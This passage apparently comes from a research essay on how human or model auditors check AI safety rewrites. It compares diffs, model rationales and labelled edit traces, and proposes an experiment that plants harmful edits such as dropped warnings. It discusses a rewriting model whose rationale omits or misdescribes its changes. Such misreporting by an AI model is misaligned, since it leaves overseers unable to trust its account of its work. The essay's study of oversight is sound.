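The linguists accepted about 65% of the model's style edits and 59% of its clarity edits, but only a third of the few style edits that people had made. Edits with the same label could evidently differ greatly in quality. Every edit had a label, so the study can't show whether labels affected the linguists' decisions.

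### When flags narrow attention

If an auditor uses labels to decide what to read, the unflagged edits may get too little attention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar problem with professional developers. The study planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. A third of the reviews started with no prior review, a third started from a review by GPT-4, and a third started from a list of all the planted problems, presented as if a program had produced it.

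Developers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked alone. GPT-4's reviews already included 42% on average, so the developers added little. They kept most of the issues GPT-4 raised, and their comments stayed close to the lines it had flagged. Across all the reviews, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review.

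The automated reviews didn't save time either, even when they were complete and correct, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The reviews also didn't change the developers' confidence. Developers who started from the complete list usually reported every planted problem, while the others typically reported half, but all three groups felt about equally sure of their work. An auditor's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how much the auditor has missed.

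Unlike these reviews, a labelled trace lists every edit, but if an auditor filters by label, the edits they skip are like the lines that GPT-4 didn't mention. Tufano and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. An auditor could similarly read a short rewrite with a plain diff before looking at the labels. This would protect against narrowed attention, but it wouldn't save any reading.

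Grouping edits by purpose may have a different benefit. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a computer game. The researchers had planted three defects in those changes. Half of the reviewers saw all the changes together, while the other half saw them separated into a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code.

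| | Changes together | Changes separated |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found by 14 reviewers (maximum 42) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Separating the changes didn't help reviewers find more defects, but it seems to have stopped them from objecting to sound code they had misunderstood. A trace that groups edits by purpose might also prevent mistaken objections to safety rewrites. The evidence for this is weak, though, because there were only seven false alarms in the whole experiment.

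### Comparing the kinds of evidence

The next table compares the options for an auditor who also has the original and the rewrite. The coverage entries follow from how each kind of evidence works, but the entries for reading effort are estimates.

| Evidence | What it guarantees | Blind spots | Reading cost | Dependence on the rewriter's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw diff | Includes every change to the compared text | Doesn't show which changes matter, or why the model made them | High for long or heavily reworded texts | None |
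| Rationale | Nothing | Anything the model leaves out or misdescribes | Low | Complete |
| Labelled trace | Includes every change, if a program can rebuild the rewrite from it; the labels have no guarantee | Mislabelled edits, and effects that no single edit shows | Low if the auditor filters by label, otherwise about the same as a diff | None for the list of edits; high for the labels if the rewriter assigns them |
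| All three together | Includes every change | Effects that no single edit shows, and errors that the labels and rationale share | Highest if the auditor reads everything | Low, if the auditor treats the rationale as a claim to check |

The rationale looks like the weakest option, but it is useful alongside the others. An auditor can cross off the edits it describes and look closely at the rest. In the paracetamol rewrite, that leaves E2 and E3, which the auditor would otherwise be most likely to miss.

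This also works with a plain diff, without intent labels. It would help less in a long rewrite where the model leaves out hundreds of trivial edits. Labels could then help sort the remaining edits, and the auditor could read a random sample of the lowest-ranked ones to estimate how many harmful edits the sorting had placed there.

Based on the table, the better choice for certification is a diff or a trace that a program has checked for missing edits. Both ensure that the auditor can read the relevant words, though the auditor may still misjudge them. For sorting, the labelled trace is the strongest option in theory, because a diff doesn't order edits by importance and a rationale can't rank edits it doesn't mention.

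### An experiment that could settle the question

A good test of the sixth premise would plant known harmful changes in safety rewrites and compare how many auditors catch with each kind of evidence. Planting matters because people often disagree about natural changes, and an experiment can't count an auditor's mistakes without a known right answer. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged whether models' rewrites of 282 claims had kept the meaning. They accepted 81.8% of the rewrites but agreed little about which ones (kappa 0.25).

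The experiment could run like this:

1. Collect safety rewrites from several fields, such as medical pages and chatbot advice, and have several readers confirm that they are acceptable.
2. Instruct the rewriting model to make one harmful change in some of them, such as strengthening a claim, deleting a permission or dropping a warning. Have it make a harmless change of similar size in the others.
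3. Remove that instruction, show the model both versions, and ask it to account for its changes.
4. Assign auditors at random to one kind of evidence, without telling them how many rewrites contain a harmful change.
5. Record which changes they reject, how long they take, and how sure they are of each verdict.

Steps 2 and 3 keep the test of the rationale fair. If the researchers planted the changes themselves after the model had written its rationale, the rationale could not mention them. If they left the instruction in place, the model might repeat it in the rationale.

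All auditors would see the original and the rewrite. They would differ in what else they got:

| Group | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| Diff | A raw diff |
| Rationale | The model's rationale |
| Checklist | A raw diff and a list of the kinds of change to look for |
| Trace | Every edit, with labels from a classifier |
| Corrected trace | The same edits, with labels that people have corrected |
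| Combination | The classifier's trace, the raw diff and the rationale |

Comparing auditors who see the trace with auditors who see the checklist would show whether labelling each edit helps more than just telling auditors which categories matter. Both groups should use the same taxonomy. If the trace fails to help, the corrected trace would show whether the problem is the classifier's mistakes or the labelling itself.

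The auditors should do the task both with and without a time limit. With too little time to read everything, they would have to rely on the evidence to sort the edits. With as much time as they wanted, they would have to approve or reject each rewrite, which is closer to certification. A trace could easily help more than a diff or a rationale under time pressure but make no difference without it.

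The sample size depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose that auditors with a diff miss 30% of the harmful changes and the researchers want to know whether a trace lowers this to 15%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *p* is their average, the number of planted harmful changes needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

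This gives about 121, which is enough for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 906.

The formula assumes independent results, but if each auditor judges several changes, the results won't be independent because a careful auditor will tend to catch more of them. The researchers should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of planted changes per auditor and *r* is the correlation between one auditor's results. With 12 changes each and a correlation of 0.1, *n* rises from 121 to about 255, which requires 22 auditors in each group. Six groups would need 132 people, and more if the researchers wanted to compare every pair of groups.

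That study would be large but affordable. Researchers could run it on model auditors first, since these cost much less and developers will probably use them for most of the checking anyway. The most important comparison is between the corrected trace and the diff with a checklist. If auditors catch no more with accurate labels than with a checklist, the sixth premise fails even with a better classifier.
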